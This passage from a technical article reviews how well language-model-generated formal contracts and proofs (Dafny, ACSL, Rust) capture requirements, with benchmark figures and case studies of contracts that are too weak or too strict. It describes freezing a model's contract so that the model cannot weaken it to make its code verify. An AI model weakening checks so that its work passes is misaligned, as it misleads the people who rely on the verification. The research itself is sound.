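| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The prompt probably caused most of this. Its worked example had no postcondition, only `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks when the program runs. For most programs, Dafny therefore proved basic properties such as termination but nothing about the result. 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the ordinary tests, but verification added little to what those tests had shown.

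The figures in the last column come from a syntactic check. A program passes if at least one `ensures` clause names a predicate or function defined in a separate specification file. The check takes under 10 milliseconds but doesn't consider what the clause means. It rejects `ensures r == 2 * x`, which may be a complete contract, and accepts a named predicate that is always true. An equivalent check for ACSL would reject the good Exams contract, which needs no separate definition. The 1.9% therefore doesn't measure how many HumanEval programs have meaningful contracts. The stronger finding is that 94.7% had no postcondition.

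Vempaty and colleagues also audited their own system, VCG, which enforces the check on every component. On one set of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. Weak specifications could have caused these failures, but so could errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

A further check of the second set used Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into runnable code and tests it on correct and incorrect outputs. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed the full evaluation, which included Post2Exe and a check on the precondition. Many programs apparently behaved correctly even though their contracts failed to describe that behavior.

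### Freezing the model's contract

In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a contract from an English requirement and a signature. The contract then stays fixed so that the model can't weaken it later. During repair, the model may change only the code and proof hints such as loop invariants. The paper's benchmark, VeriCodeBench, has 100 problems each in C, Java, Rust and Python.

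The benchmark scores the model's contract against a hidden list of required clauses. A guarantee earns credit if it implies the required one, and a precondition earns credit if the required one implies it. For Exams, `requires k >= 3*n` earns no credit because it excludes valid inputs. A problem counts as solved only if the program verifies and the contract covers every clause on the list.

Qian and colleagues also built CodeNova, which first has the model break the English into separate requirements, translate them into a contract and review the result. It then uses the verifier's output to plan repairs. These are the results for the 100 C problems:

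| Method | DeepSeek V3.2: verified | DeepSeek V3.2: solved | Claude Sonnet 5: verified | Claude Sonnet 5: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain contract, one attempt | 34 | 8 | 73 | 30 |
| Plain contract, with repair | 60 | 11 | 80 | 33 |
| CodeNova contract, one attempt | 30 | 12 | 56 | 23 |
| CodeNova contract, with repair | 54 | 17 | 77 | 31 |

With plain contracts, repair got 26 more of DeepSeek's programs verified but solved only three more problems, because repairing code doesn't add requirements missing from the contract. CodeNova's contracts covered more of the requirements for both models and helped DeepSeek solve more C problems, but Claude solved slightly more with plain contracts and repair.

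More complete contracts can also be harder to satisfy. One C function adds the value at address `b` to the value at address `a`. CodeNova's contract also required `*b` to stay the same, and WP timed out on that goal. The goal is false as written because the contract had no `\separated` clause, so `a` and `b` could be the same address.

The scoring can be too strict or too generous. In one Rust problem, a single equation between the shortened vector and part of the old one earned two of three points. Separate clauses for the length and the contents earned all three, though such an equation would normally imply both. The published formula requires only one matching precondition, so an Exams contract with the correct clauses and an extra `requires k >= 3*n` would still get full marks. The body `*out = 0;` would then verify and count as a solution. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that coverage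 doesn't rule out overly restrictive contracts.

Their results also support VeCoGen's choice to start from a supplied contract. In single attempts, DeepSeek verified 69 C programs with a contract written by the researchers and 34 with its own, while Claude verified 87 and 73. A model's own contract may lack a condition that the proof needs. In a problem about doubling the elements of an array, verification of Claude's program timed out under Claude's own contract but succeeded under the supplied one, which explicitly ruled out overflow.

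### Checking the contract

The simplest safeguard is to verify a known good solution against the contract, as Sevenhuijsen and colleagues did for VeCoSet. But all three faulty Exams contracts would pass this check, because the correct program satisfies each of them. Finding a weak contract requires examples that it should reject.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) tests contracts with examples they should accept and examples they should reject. One of its functions removes the element at index k from an array. Indices start at 0, so k must be less than the array's size. For an array of five elements, the precondition k < size − 1 is too strict because it rejects the valid call with k = 4, and k < size + 1 is too loose because it accepts the invalid call with k = 5. *VERINA* tests postconditions with wrong outputs, made by altering correct ones.

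Applied to the Exams contracts, different tests find different mistakes:

| Check | Swapped bounds | `\|\|` for `&&` | Missing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct program verifies | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| `requires` allows n = 4, k = 10 | Found | Missed | Missed |
| `ensures` rejects 3 for n = 4, k = 16 | Missed | Found | Missed |
| `ensures` rejects 0 for n = 4, k = 10 | Missed | Found | Found |

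Tests reveal the missing case only if the person or program choosing them includes a wrong output for a total below 3n. Wang and colleagues measured how often tests miss such omissions by weakening 415 postconditions. Their tests detected 334 of the changes (about 80%). Tests of preconditions also had gaps. When they deleted N > 0 from one contract, no test detected the change because every invalid input also broke another condition.

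Another safeguard is to have a second expert review the contracts, as was done for VeCoSet. But experts can also overlook omissions, and published contracts contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues screened the 762 reference contracts in their own study, selected 61 for review and found probable defects in 36. After a missing guarantee was restored to one of these, it was equivalent to 10 of the 11 model-written contracts that had disagreed with it.

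If a trusted program already exists, a tool can compare the new code with it. In their spec2code experiment, Patil and colleagues used DiffKemp, which tries to show that two C programs behave identically. It couldn't show that any generated program behaved identically to Scania's original, even when WP had proved every goal. By inspecting the code, the researchers found that the contracts didn't specify all of the original's behaviour. The generated programs also had extra side effects because the researchers had turned ghost variables into real ones.

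DiffKemp can also fail on equivalent programs if their structure differs too much, so a failed comparison is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove an error. The tool sorted five verified versions of the power steering module into three groups. Patil and colleagues take this as evidence that the contract allowed several interpretations, but an input on which two versions gave different outputs would be stronger evidence. The method also needs an existing program to compare against, which a new function won't have, and it would treat any bug in that program as correct behaviour.

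Li and colleagues instead trace contracts to written requirements. In their system, Accord, a model first describes in English what each function needs and what its callers rely on. A person reviews each proposed precondition and the uses it would exclude. The model then writes the formal contracts and proofs, and a person compares the final contracts with the approved description.

Examining a function's callers helps expose a contract that is too weak for them. If the contract of a function that adds an element to a list guarantees only that the result is a list, Accord strengthens it to require that the result be the new element followed by the old list. Accord also constructs a sequence of calls that uses every function in a library's interface and proves that the conditions at each step can be met, which rules out contradictory preconditions.

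Li and colleagues proved memory safety for 259 C functions with about 26 hours of human review. For only two of their seven cases, they also proved that the code computes the right results. They acknowledge that reviewers can miss omissions or unjustified restrictions.

One review found a bug in code for the digital signature scheme SLH-DSA. The model had written a precondition that callers must choose an algorithm before supplying a buffer of random bytes. The function's own proof didn't need this condition, so the reviewer checked what would happen if a caller supplied the buffer first. Before a caller chooses an algorithm, the expected buffer length is 0, so the code accepts an empty buffer. Choosing the algorithm then sets the length to 16, and a later function reads 16 bytes from the empty buffer. The precondition excluded this order of calls from the proof, but the code still allowed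 it. The library's developers have since fixed the bug by no longer storing the buffer between calls.
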